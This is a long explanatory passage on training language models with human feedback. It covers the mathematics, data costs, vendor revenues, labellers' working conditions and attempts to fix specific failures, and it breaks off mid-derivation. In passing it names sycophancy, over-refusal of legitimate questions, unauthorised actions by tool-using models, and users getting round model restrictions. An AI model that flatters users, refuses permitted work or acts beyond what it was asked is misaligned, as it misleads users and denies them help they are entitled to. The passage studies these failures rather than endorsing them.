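# Fixing unreliable language models with human feedback: what it costs, which errors remain and when the gains level off

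## How training on human feedback works, and what it was expected to fix

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. During pretraining, its developer runs it over an enormous collection of documents, mostly from the web, and adjusts it to give a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. The resulting base model can continue text but does not dependably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows what a large base model from Meta wrote when given an unfinished sentence about the American president in 2006. It supplied the right name, then continued with other politicians, internet gambling law and a note on the calendar.

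Developers therefore train the base model further. In one part of this training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's answers, and the developer fits a score to those judgements and trains the model to produce answers that score highly. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues used people's choices between clips of play to train software agents on Atari games. They also used about 900 human judgements to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which was more graceful than the one produced by a scoring rule that the researchers had spent two hours writing by hand. People can often recognise good behaviour even when they cannot specify it. Researchers applied the method to language models from 2019, and OpenAI used it in 2022 for InstructGPT and then for ChatGPT.

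Developers also rely on it to repair faults, and whether it repairs them well is a matter of dispute.

### From an invented citation to a retrained model

Suppose a user asks a model for a peer-reviewed study on whether afternoon naps improve memory in people over sixty. The model replies with two surnames, a journal, a year and page numbers, but no such article exists. Researchers call this a hallucination, meaning a plausible statement that is false or unsupported but presented as fact. References follow a regular format, which a text predictor can reproduce long before it can identify the right article.

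Training on human feedback starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example answers. Paid labellers write the reply they would like to see, such as a reference to a real article or an admission that the model knows of none. The model trains on these replies with the same next-token objective as before, except that only the tokens of the answer count towards the loss. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 prompts at this stage. A labeller who cites a real article knows that it exists, but a model without that knowledge may learn only that questions of this sort get a reference. The examples also include no bad answers, so the model gets no signal about what to avoid.

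Preference comparisons supply that signal. The developer samples several answers to one prompt and asks a labeller to compare them. Suppose answer A is the invented reference, and answer B admits to knowing no specific study and suggests a medical database. A labeller who checks the reference will choose B. The comparison records that B beat A on this prompt, but not by how much or why. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings on 33,000 prompts.

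People cannot judge every answer that a model produces during training, so the developer fits a reward model to the comparisons. This is usually the fine-tuned language model itself with an extra layer that outputs a single number. The standard fitting rule comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the chance that a judge prefers one item depends only on the difference between two scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use a loss, the quantity that training drives down, that is equivalent to

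$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\big(1+e^{-m_i}\big), \qquad m_i = r_\phi(x_i,\,a_i) - r_\phi(x_i,\,b_i)$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons. In comparison $i$, $x_i$ is the prompt, $a_i$ is the answer the labeller preferred, and $b_i$ is the one the labeller rejected. $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, so $m_i$ is the preferred answer's lead. The reward model gives the labeller's choice a probability of $1/(1+e^{-m_i})$, and the loss falls as that probability rises.

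If the reward model first scores the invented reference at 1.0 and the honest reply at 0.5, it gives the labeller's actual choice a probability of 0.38, and the loss is 0.97. If the scores change to 0.2 and 2.2, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. Adding ten to both scores would change neither the probability nor the loss.

The reward model learns which features of a text went along with the labellers' choices, but it can't check whether a reference exists. If most labellers never looked the references up, a confidently stated but invented reference may score fairly well.

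In the last stage the developer trains the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The policy writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts here, with no human labels at all. The objective is

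$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

$\pi_\theta$ is the policy, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, normally the product of supervised fine-tuning, which is held fixed. The expectation, written $\mathbb{E}$, is the average score over prompts $x$ from the set $\mathcal{D}$ and the answers $y$ that the policy writes. $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and is zero when they match. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalized. Developers include the KL penalty because the reward model is accurate only on text resembling what the labellers judged. *Open Problems and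 Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) notes that without the penalty, language models often learn to output nonsense.

The ideal solution to this objective has an exact form, which Rafailov and colleagues use as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

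where $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. In practice training only approximates it, but it makes the citation example calculable. Suppose the starting model gives the invented reference a probability of 60 per cent and the honest reply 2 per cent, odds of 30 to 1, and suppose the honest reply scores two points higher. With $\beta = 1$, the odds shift by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, and the retrained model still produces the invention four times as often as the honest reply. With $\beta = 0.5$ the factor is $e^4$, about 55, and the honest reply comes out ahead by nearly two to one. The human judgements are the same in both cases. The formula also sets a limit on the whole procedure, since an answer to which the starting model gives no probability stays at zero whatever its score. Feedback of this kind reweights what the model could already write; it does not hand over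 the missing article.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rearranges that formula to express an answer's score as $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting model, plus a term that cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. The developer can then put this implied score into the reward model's loss and train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

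As the policy changes, its answers become less like those the labellers saw, and the reward model scores them less accurately. Developers therefore usually collect new comparisons on the new policy's answers and repeat the cycle. According to a September revision of Lambert's book, leading models by 2026 go through many rounds of this, and RLHF is one of several components of their training. The others include training on verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as a unit test or a known answer. Lambert says preference training mainly helps with style and with subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify, and brings a smaller gain in capability. That is a more modest job than making a model dependable, although he also rejects the view that such training is superficial.

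### What the method was supposed to repair

RLHF was expected to fix faults that Ouyang and colleagues traced to the training objective of GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time. GPT-3 made up facts, produced biased or toxic text, or did not follow instructions. It had been trained to predict the next token on a web page, which is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, so making the model bigger would not by itself fix these faults. Training on people's judgements of whole answers would target helpfulness and safety directly.

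Their results confirmed much of this. Labellers preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to those from the equally large GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the same GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising a passage, the rate of made-up information fell from 41 to 21 per cent. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests for false answers, truthful and informative replies became about twice as common. Toxic output fell by about a quarter when the prompt asked for respectful language. Two tests for social bias showed no significant improvement.

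None of these figures quite covers invented citations like the nap study. A labeller can check a summary against the source in the prompt, but someone has to look up a citation that the model produced from whatever it retained from pretraining. The preference rates measure which answer people liked, which overlaps with reliability but isn't the same. The feedback training also lowered scores on several public tests of reading comprehension, common-sense completion and translation, though Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced this loss by mixing ordinary pretraining updates back in. They reported that the finished model could still make up facts, hedge at length over simple questions and miss a false premise in an instruction.

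### Kinds of unreliability

A reliability failure is an error on a task that users reasonably expect the model to do correctly, to do every time, or to decline. An invented citation is an example of the simplest kind, a wrong answer.

A model can also answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, or get it wrong only because the user asked for a "paper" instead of a "study". Average accuracy doesn't show this inconsistency. If a model produces a correct reference nine times in ten and its runs are independent, it will produce ten correct references in a row only about 35 per cent of the time, which matters to someone compiling a bibliography.

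Misplaced confidence is a separate fault, because a user can accept a doubtful reference if it comes with a warning. A model is well calibrated when its stated or implied confidence matches how often it is correct. Feedback training can make calibration worse. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's own finding that RLHF worsened GPT-4's calibration on question answering.

Declining to answer, or abstention, is the right response only when the model does not know the answer. A developer who penalises invented references heavily enough may end up with a model that will not name even the most famous article in a field. Labellers can encourage this, because people choosing text to satisfy a set of constraints sometimes favour evasive answers.

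Finally, a model with access to files, email or a browser can take an action that nobody authorised. For example, a user might ask it to check a reference list, and it might rewrite or submit the manuscript. The text it writes alongside the action may be accurate, so a labeller who sees only the text could miss the failure.

A developer who tracks a single error count can mistake a shift from one of these kinds of error to another for progress. If a model stops inventing references but starts refusing half of the legitimate questions, it makes fewer false statements, but the user with the nap question may be no better served.

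### The critics' claim

Within a few months of ChatGPT's release, several AI safety researchers were arguing that training on human feedback would not be enough to fix unreliable models. They said that human feedback is costly, that it leaves some errors uncorrected, and that further effort brings smaller and smaller gains.

One critic roughly estimated that OpenAI had spent about a million dollars on feedback data for ChatGPT, which still failed at ordinary tasks. The argument was that fixing the remaining failures could take much more effort. More advanced systems would need more complex data, which could become too expensive, and there might not be enough people qualified to judge the answers. Other critics argued that RLHF and fine-tuning had not worked well so far, and that models remained unhelpful, untruthful and inconsistent. They expected more powerful models to fail in worse ways,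 because stronger optimisation would push them into increasingly extreme cases.

The claim that the gains level off is the least developed of the three. These critics inferred it from the state of the technology in early 2023 and did not plot errors against the amount of feedback. A model that still fails after a million dollars' worth of judgements might be gaining less and less from further feedback, or it might equally still be improving quickly.

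Casper and colleagues surveyed the errors that remain after RLHF. They pointed out that models trained this way still hallucinated, leaked private information, showed political bias and gave way to users who tried to get around their restrictions. Some were also sycophantic, agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. The survey's classification of causes is more useful than this list, which doesn't show how many other failures the training removed. The classification covers collecting feedback, fitting the reward model, training the policy, and the interaction between the reward model and the policy. Casper and colleagues label 13 problems tractable, meaning that better practice within RLHF could address them, and 10 fundamental, meaning that overcoming them would require a method other than RLHF.

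Invented citations involve both tractable and fundamental problems. If labellers skip the database search because they are paid by the item, the problem is tractable, since a developer can pay them for the time. It is harder to judge whether a real article supports the claim attached to it, and the survey describes this as a fundamental limit. In one experiment it cites, people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. Coverage is another fundamental problem. The training set is finite, so even if every judgement is correct, a model that has stopped inventing medical references may go on inventing legal ones.

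Comparing answers head to head also loses information, because it doesn't record how much better one answer is than the other. Casper and colleagues imagine an evaluator who always values one type of answer at 1, but recognises the merit of a second type only 40 per cent of the time, valuing it at 10 when they do and at 0 when they don't. The second type has an average value of 4 but loses most of the comparisons, so the reward model learns to favour the first.

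Casper and colleagues say that many of these fundamental problems can be alleviated, though not eliminated, within RLHF. They call the distinction between fundamental problems and the rest soft, and several of their classifications marginal. They also concede that one of the ten, the difficulty of representing a diverse society with a single reward function, is a problem for AI alignment in general. It follows from the survey that some errors will survive any amount of feedback, but not that there must be many of them or that the next round is a waste of money.

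### The developers' expectation

OpenAI designed its procedure on the assumption that repeating it would help. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from customers trying out an earlier InstructGPT, so use of one version provided prompts for training the next. They wrote that the comparison and policy stages "can be iterated continuously", but concluded only that the approach was promising and that much remained to be done on safety and reliability.

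Lambert thinks events proved the optimists right. After ChatGPT, many companies doubted that they needed RLHF, and he says those that embraced it early came out ahead. He also points to a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI whose average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers changed essentially only the training after pretraining. Lambert has built such models himself, and commercial success is weak evidence about error rates. The benchmark gain is stronger evidence, but it reflects all the training after pretraining, and human feedback is only one part of that.

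The critics disagreed about what would happen as models improved. The one who had estimated the cost of ChatGPT's feedback also predicted, without high confidence, that ordinary failures would disappear with more engineering effort and more capable models. The blunter critics expected stronger models to misbehave more egregiously. If the milder forecast is right, a developer with an unreliable model may save money by waiting for a better base model instead of paying for another round of comparisons, but if the harsher one is right, the better base model will bring worse failures of its own.

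## What human feedback costs in money and labour

Waiting for a better base model saves money only if another round of comparisons is expensive, and a developer can estimate that before hiring anyone. The cost depends on the number of comparisons, the minutes each one takes, the raters' hourly pay and the number of raters who judge each item. If an outside company supplies the raters, its own share comes on top:

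$$C = \frac{N \cdot k \cdot (t/60) \cdot w}{1-g}$$

Here $N$ is the number of comparisons, $k$ the number of raters per comparison, $t$ the minutes a rater spends on each comparison, and $w$ the raters' hourly pay. The variable $g$ is the share of the customer's payment that the vendor keeps, which is zero if the developer hires raters directly.

Suppose a developer wants a million comparisons, each made by one rater hired directly rather than through a vendor. If raters earn 20 dollars an hour and take five minutes per comparison, the job takes about 83,000 hours and costs 1.7 million dollars. If specialists earn 100 dollars an hour and take half an hour per comparison, it takes 500,000 hours and costs 50 million dollars. These figures are illustrative, but the gap between them is realistic. In five minutes, a rater can read two short replies about afternoon naps and pick the one that sounds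 better. Checking whether an article cited in a reply exists takes longer, and judging whether the article supports the reply's claim about memory may take half an hour and require someone who knows the field.

| A million comparisons (illustration) | 5 minutes at 20 dollars an hour | 30 minutes at 100 dollars an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, no vendor | 1.7 million dollars | 50 million dollars |
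| Three raters, no vendor | 5 million dollars | 150 million dollars |
| Three raters, vendor keeps a third | 7.5 million dollars | 225 million dollars |

Developers pay for second and third raters because raters often disagree. Ten thousand comparisons, at ten minutes each and $40 an hour, cost about $67,000, or $100,000 through a vendor that keeps a third of the fee. A developer fixing one known fault would start with far fewer comparisons. These figures leave out the developer's own staff, writing prompts, training and checking raters, and the computing time for retraining.

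### What the early models needed

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues collected more comparisons per sitting than the formula assumes, by having labellers rank four to nine answers to a prompt at once. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so each sitting produced between 6 and 36, and 33,000 prompts produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million. Each comparison is cheaper because the labeller reads each answer only once. However, the comparisons within one ranking overlap heavily, so the reward model learns less from 36 of them than from 36 separate judgements.

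These sizes give a rough check on the critic's estimate that OpenAI spent about a million dollars on feedback data for ChatGPT. InstructGPT's labellers did about 46,000 pieces of work, counting each example answer and each ranking as one. Even if each piece took a full hour at 20 dollars an hour, the total would be 920,000 dollars, so a million dollars would have paid for a dataset of that size. OpenAI has not published the size of ChatGPT's dataset, which may have been much larger, so the estimate is plausible only as an order of magnitude.

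Meta reported that raters made about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, the open model it released in July 2023. At the lower of the two illustrative rates, these would cost 2.4 million dollars. Lambert estimates that all of Llama 2's training after pretraining cost roughly 10 to 20 million dollars, and that the same stage for Llama 3.1 a year later cost more than 50 million. Meta has not confirmed either figure, and both include work other than human judgements. Even if the whole Llama 2 sum had gone on comparisons, each would have cost between 7 and 14 dollars.

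### What data vendors earned by 2026

Developers now buy much of this work from specialist vendors, whose revenues give a better idea of current spending. Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, recruits professionals on contract and sells their work to AI developers. Its gross revenue in the first half of 2026 was 614 million dollars, 70 per cent more than in the whole of 2025, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91 per cent of this revenue came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. Mercor has told investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

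Gross revenue includes what the vendor passes on to its workers. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, puts the contractors' share at about two thirds, which would be about 410 million dollars in six months. At that share, a customer pays about 1.50 dollars for each dollar that reaches a contractor. Mercor's gross margin was about 27 per cent in 2025 and 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026.

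Mercor's annualised revenue reached roughly 2 billion dollars by June 2026, up from 760 million four months earlier, according to the Turkish news site bianet. Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, not money already received. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than 4 million dollars a day. Over a year that would be about 1.5 billion dollars, or about three quarters of the annualised revenue, so the two reports are consistent.

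Mercor's rivals operate on a similar scale. Surge AI took in about 1.2 billion dollars in 2024, a figure that 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese account of the trade, attributes to a Forbes interview with Surge's founder, Edwin Chen. *Feeding the machine*, an article in The Verge, gives 870 million dollars for Scale AI in the same period. Inc. Russia relays more recent TechCrunch figures for two smaller vendors. Handshake passed 1 billion dollars in annualised gross revenue earlier in 2026, and Micro1 went from 100 million to 500 million in eight months. Inc. Russia writes that such companies keep 60 to 70 per cent of gross revenue, but its figure of 150 to 200 million dollars for Micro1's net revenue fits only if they pay that share out.

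Hovde, policy director at an American advocacy group, wrote in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (2025) that each leading AI laboratory was spending roughly 1 billion dollars a year on data annotation. Adding this spending to the vendors' revenues would count much of the same money twice.

Chinese developers buy from the same companies. Forbes reported in August 2026 that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about 500 million dollars a year with American data-labelling firms, and many outlets have repeated the figure. The evidence for it is thin. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* points out that it came from two entrepreneurs in the business, who told Forbes they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* found at least nine American vendors doing business with Chinese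 laboratories, some far more dependent on that business than others. Mercor made about 2 per cent of its second-quarter revenue in China, while AfterQuery reportedly makes half of its 100 million dollars a year there.

### What the money buys

These totals combine preference comparisons with several other products, and the vendors have not published a breakdown, so none of them is the price of RLHF alone.

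Vendors sell rubrics, which list the conditions that a good answer to a particular task must meet. A lawyer writing one for a contract review might require the answer to find the missing liability clause and cite the right statute. Some tasks need forty or fifty conditions, and a few need over a hundred, according to 硅星人Pro. Vendors also sell training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can attempt a task repeatedly. To train a model to file expenses, the vendor builds a mock accounting system, supplies the invoices and adds a check that the amounts and dates match. ChinaTalk gives the example of a copy of PowerPoint, sold with a rubric that consultants or designers wrote for judging the slides. Other products include tests that measure a model without training it, and Micro1 pays people to record household tasks for training robots.

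Developers turned to these products because they were dissatisfied with preference ratings, as Josh Dzieza explains in a March 2026 Verge feature on the data trade, in a passage reprinted by beSpacific. Training on people's grades had produced chatbots that were "very good at sounding smart but still too unreliable to be useful". Software was the exception, because automatic checks could supply the training signal. Developers have since paid professionals billions of dollars to write similar tests for finance, advertising and other work that had no automatic checks.

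The critics predicted that better models would need more complex and more expensive data, and that has happened. But the growth in spending since 2023 doesn't show that the same fixes have become more expensive, because developers are largely buying something else.

A comparison gives the reward model information about two answers, and the developer pays again for the next two. A rubric or an environment costs far more to make, but it can score every answer that any later model gives to the task. 硅星人Pro reports that Chinese developers offer between 1,000 and 3,000 yuan (roughly 150 to 440 dollars) for one record of how a user behaved in an application, and around 10,000 yuan (about 1,500 dollars) for a full record of someone doing a piece of work. Even the half-hour expert comparison in the illustration costs only 50 dollars. Vendors base their quotes for expert-made material mainly on what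 the expert normally earns and how long the job takes, so the pay and time terms of the formula still apply.

### Who does the work

The lowest-paid work on record in ChatGPT's history was labelling disturbing text, rather than comparing answers. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in Time that, from November 2021, OpenAI had sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing company with staff in Kenya. Some described child sexual abuse, torture or murder in detail. Workers labelled the passages so that OpenAI could train a detector for such material, and took home between 1.32 and 2 dollars an hour. OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a price of 12.50 dollars an hour. Sama replied that this also covered infrastructure, team leaders and quality checks, and that workers could earn up to 3.74 dollars an hour after tax. Workers told Perrigo that the reading had scarred them mentally.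 Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early.

According to TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share*, vendors such as Scale AI at first hired people in poor countries for fairly simple labelling, and Mercor was among the first to recruit highly skilled Americans instead. By 2024 some companies were hiring doctors and lawyers as labellers, according to Fortune (2024). Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it had taken on 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80 per cent of them in the United States. Some work ten hours a week and others forty or more. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes the work as close to editing because it mostly involves judging whether a text is clear and accurate.

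Pay varies widely. *Feeding the machine* notes that DataAnnotation, Surge's labelling platform, has paid around 30 dollars an hour. A copywriter whom Dzieza calls Katya answered an advertisement for work at 45 dollars an hour and up. A few specialists make 1,000 dollars an hour, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), and Mercor contractors told its columnist that the pay was excellent. Mercor's 4 million dollars a day, divided among 30,000 people, comes to about 130 dollars each, but that average is a poor guide to the hourly rate because many of them work part-time.

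Data workers' earnings depend on how long projects last as well as on the hourly rate. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers in the data trade for a feature that 科技迷M (2026) republished in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*. One worker, Katya, had her first project stop two days after she joined, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. A later project was almost identical, except that she also had to find requests the model failed on, in the same time and for eight dollars an hour less. Almost everyone he interviewed described the same shift to harder tasks, shorter time limits and lower pay.

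Monitoring software called Insightful times Mercor's contractors to the second, and the company may deduct time that the software classes as unproductive. One contractor, a television writer, began switching it off while he read his instructions, to look faster. When a task ran over time, he turned the software off and finished the work unpaid. The companies say they need such software to record hours accurately and to stop workers from cheating by using AI to do the work.

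Some workers use chatbots to help with their tasks. One retail specialist, whose limit for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, turned Insightful off and asked two chatbots how to write a request that they could not answer. In the formula, cutting $t$ from eight hours to three and a half reduces the labour cost by 56 per cent. But the customer may then be paying for a chatbot's work sold as human expertise, which the budget would not show.

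A contractor whom bianet calls Victoria told a similar story about another project. The client cut the time allowed for each task, and she lost her pay on any that ran over. The number of workers tripled, and her paid time dropped from twenty hours a week to three hours in her last two weeks, though she spent many more hours waiting unpaid at her screen. In April 2026 Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time and intrusive monitoring. Workers have also brought class actions against Surge over wages, and others have sued Mercor over a security breach that exposed their recorded interviews and screenshots.

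Journalists chose these cases, and most of the workers spoke under false names for fear of losing their jobs, so the cases don't show what share of contractors has had the same experience. The contractors who praised the pay are no more representative. But the accounts agree on how the work is organised, and they suggest that it takes more time than the vendors bill for.

### Comparing the cost with compute

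The critic who put the cost of ChatGPT's feedback at a million dollars added that training GPT-3 had cost about the same. That was about right for repeating the training when he wrote, but too low by a factor of four or five for the original. GPT-3's training took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. In 2020 the cloud company Lambda estimated the cost at 4.6 million dollars, assuming the graphics chips of that period and its lowest rental price. By early 2023 a developer could do the same work with roughly 700,000 hours of rented chip time at perhaps 1.50 to 2 dollars an hour, or 1 to 1.4 million dollars in total. The critic also conceded in a note that a million dollars was not really expensive, and offered it as a lower bound.

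The feedback stages needed little computing. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the reinforcement learning for their largest model took less than 2 per cent of the computation used to train GPT-3.

Meta reported using 3.3 million hours of chip time to pretrain the whole Llama 2 family, which would cost 5 to 7 million dollars at the same rental prices. Lambert estimates that everything after pretraining cost 10 to 20 million. Pretraining the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million hours on newer chips, worth some 60 million dollars at 2 dollars an hour, and he puts the later work at more than 50 million. If his estimates are close, the work after pretraining cost about as much as pretraining itself, or more.

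However, the final training run is only a small part of what a leading developer spends on computing. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about 7 billion dollars on compute in 2024. Of this, 5 billion went to research and training, mostly experiments, and the rest to running models for users. Hovde's figure of roughly 1 billion a year for data is about a fifth of that 5 billion. The ratio is only a guide, because the two figures are a year apart and neither is audited. According to Inc. Russia, some researchers think that spending on data could eventually match spending on compute.

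The largest developers can still afford human feedback, despite critics' fears that it would become too expensive, and their purchases have grown quickly. But 50 million dollars may be more than the entire budget of a university group or a small company. These developers rely on public datasets and small purchases, or on judgements by another model, which Lambert prices at under a cent each, compared with a dollar or more for a person's.

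### What the next model can reuse

A developer who has paid for one round of human feedback can reuse the prompts and most of the example answers for the next model. Comparisons can also be reused. Meta trained Llama 2's reward models on 1.4 million of its own comparisons and about 1.5 million from public datasets, some of which other companies had collected for very different models. Meta saw no harm from the older public data and kept it in.

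The comparisons still become outdated, because the next model makes different mistakes. It might cite a real author and a real journal but get the article wrong, and the old comparisons contain few examples of that. Meta collected its comparisons in weekly batches for this reason. Developers therefore have to pay raters to compare new answers for every model, and pay to check the result.

Rubrics and environments last longer, and vendors can sell some of them more than once. Inc. Russia reports that Micro1 makes a gross margin of 80 to 90 per cent on ready-made data of this kind. According to ChinaTalk, American laboratories may pay four or five times the usual price for an exclusive product to stop competitors from training on it. A developer that buys 100,000 items may turn them into 300,000 by varying them, so the vendor cannot easily sell it more of the same and has to move to another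 branch of law or medicine.

Even exclusive material loses value as models improve. Once a newer model can produce good slides, a developer can use its output as training examples and has little reason to pay for a slide-making environment. Some developers already ask only for tasks that their current model fails. Such tasks get harder to write as the model improves, and one worker told Dzieza that writing them sounds easy but is really hard.

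## Repairing a model one failure at a time

A developer who finds a prompt that breaks the current model can attempt a targeted repair, which means collecting feedback on that one fault and training the model on it. More work is needed after that, because the repair may fix the model's response to that prompt and no others.

### The steps of a repair

The developer first has to reproduce the failure. A model generates its words partly at random, so one invented reference in a customer's complaint might come from a fault that appears in six runs out of ten or in one out of a thousand. The developer runs the customer's question about afternoon naps a few hundred times, with the model version and sampling settings fixed, and counts the answers that contain an invented reference.

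Next, the developer writes or collects prompts related to the failure. Some change the wording ("paper" for "study"), and others change the topic to caffeine or contract law. Some should ask for famous articles, which the model should name. Before training starts, the developer holds back some of these prompts, ideally including all the prompts on one topic.

Labellers then compare sampled answers. In the earlier example, only 2 per cent of the model's answers were admissions that it knew of no study. About 8 per cent of four-answer sets would include such an admission, so in most sets labellers would have to choose among invented answers. To get more honest answers to compare, the developer can draw many more samples per prompt, or pay labellers to write honest replies and fine-tune the model on them before the comparisons begin.

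The developer usually mixes the new comparisons with the old ones, refits the reward model and trains the policy again. Training on the new data alone is cheaper, but the model is then more likely to get worse at something it used to do well.

A retest on the original prompts shows whether the training changed anything, but not whether the model has stopped inventing sources or has only learned what to write about naps. The developer can find that out by testing the model on the reworded prompts and the topic held back from training. If inventions fall from 60 to 1 per cent on naps but only from 60 to 50 per cent on contract law, the training has corrected the model's answers about naps without removing its general tendency to invent sources.

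Tests on unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic or translation, show what the repair damaged. They have to include prompts that the old model answered correctly, because a score on old failures alone can't get worse. The developer also checks whether the model now refuses questions about the famous articles instead of answering them wrongly.

### Early corrections to GPT-3 and ChatGPT

Critics of GPT-3 argued about repairs of this kind from 2022, mostly without running all of these tests. In January of that year, Gary Smith, an economist at Pomona College, asked GPT-3 whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed. He got four contradictory answers, one of which included a question about whether he had a TV. Smith's *The AI Illusion* (Mind Matters, 2022) reports that the answers were sensible when he tried again on 18 March. He found some new failures the same day, including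 the answer that a box is easier to catch than an angry cat because boxes are larger. When he repeated these questions on 19 March, seven answers had improved.

After reading about InstructGPT's labellers, Smith concluded that they were correcting the answers by hand. A reworded question seemed to confirm this. GPT-3 now recommended a match over a bat for starting a campfire, but when he asked whether a box or a match was better, it replied that there was no definitive answer.

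The statistician Andrew Gelman repeated the claim in his blog post *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) and later added a correction. A spokesperson had told the reporter Katyanna Quach that OpenAI "does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers", and Smith now said he had been mistaken.

The change between January and March has a simpler explanation. On 27 January, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that the InstructGPT models had become the default for customers, so Smith was probably comparing two different models. The second had been trained on human feedback, which may well be why it answered better, even if nobody had seen his questions.

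The overnight changes are harder to explain. One of Gelman's readers sent the campfire question several times and got three answers that recommended a match and one that allowed either a match or a bat. If each of Smith's seven questions had the same three-in-four chance of a good answer, all seven would get good answers on the second day about 13 per cent of the time. The chance is higher if he left out questions whose answers stayed bad. Luck is therefore a plausible explanation, though Gelman thought an unannounced update was also possible.

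In *Humans pretending to be robots pretending to be human*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant ran the missing retest. The model gave the corrected answer, no, every time the participant repeated Smith's question whether grape juice tastes better with sour milk. It also answered no when the participant replaced the milk with sour cream. When wine replaced the juice, the model went back to saying that there was no definitive answer, and when asked whether one *should* add the milk, it suggested that the mixture might be refreshing. The participant took this as a sign that people had supplied the answer. Others replied that Smith had been fooled by randomness. Three rewordings can't settle the dispute, and a model that had learned a little from similar examples would behave the same way.

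Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had a larger collection of failures. Their paper *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* lists 157 tests from August 2020. The blogger Scott Alexander later tried six of the failed prompts on a newer version, which got four of them clearly right. Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that some specific examples had been fixed but the general problems had not. He added that outsiders could not rule out that OpenAI had put the examples into its training data, but he offered no evidence that it had.

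Davis then reran the whole set on the newer version. He found fewer absurd answers and some old errors corrected, but some answers had got worse, and the overall improvement was much smaller than Alexander's six prompts had suggested. Alexander had tested only prompts that the old version got wrong, so he could not have noticed correct answers that got worse.

Within a few years, GPT-4 solved Marcus's examples. Participants in *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* disagreed about whether OpenAI had trained it on those examples, and one reported that it did just as well on a couple of reworded versions. GPT-4 was a new and more capable model, so these tests can't show how much of the improvement came from its greater capability and how much from any repair.

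ChatGPT's first updates may have fixed one problem by creating another. The critic who had estimated the cost of its feedback wrote that the version of 15 December 2022 was harder to talk out of its restrictions, but annoyed users by repeating that it was an AI developed by OpenAI. According to the critic, the complaints pushed OpenAI to release the version of 9 January 2023, which was much easier to get round again. The critic promised a benchmark comparison but gave no figures, so the evidence is only anecdotal.

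### Why a repair leaves some failures behind

Even a well-labelled repair doesn't bring a failure's probability to zero, for a reason that lies in the training objective. For a single prompt, that objective is the average reward minus the KL penalty, and it can be rearranged:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big] \;=\; \beta\log Z \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big]$$

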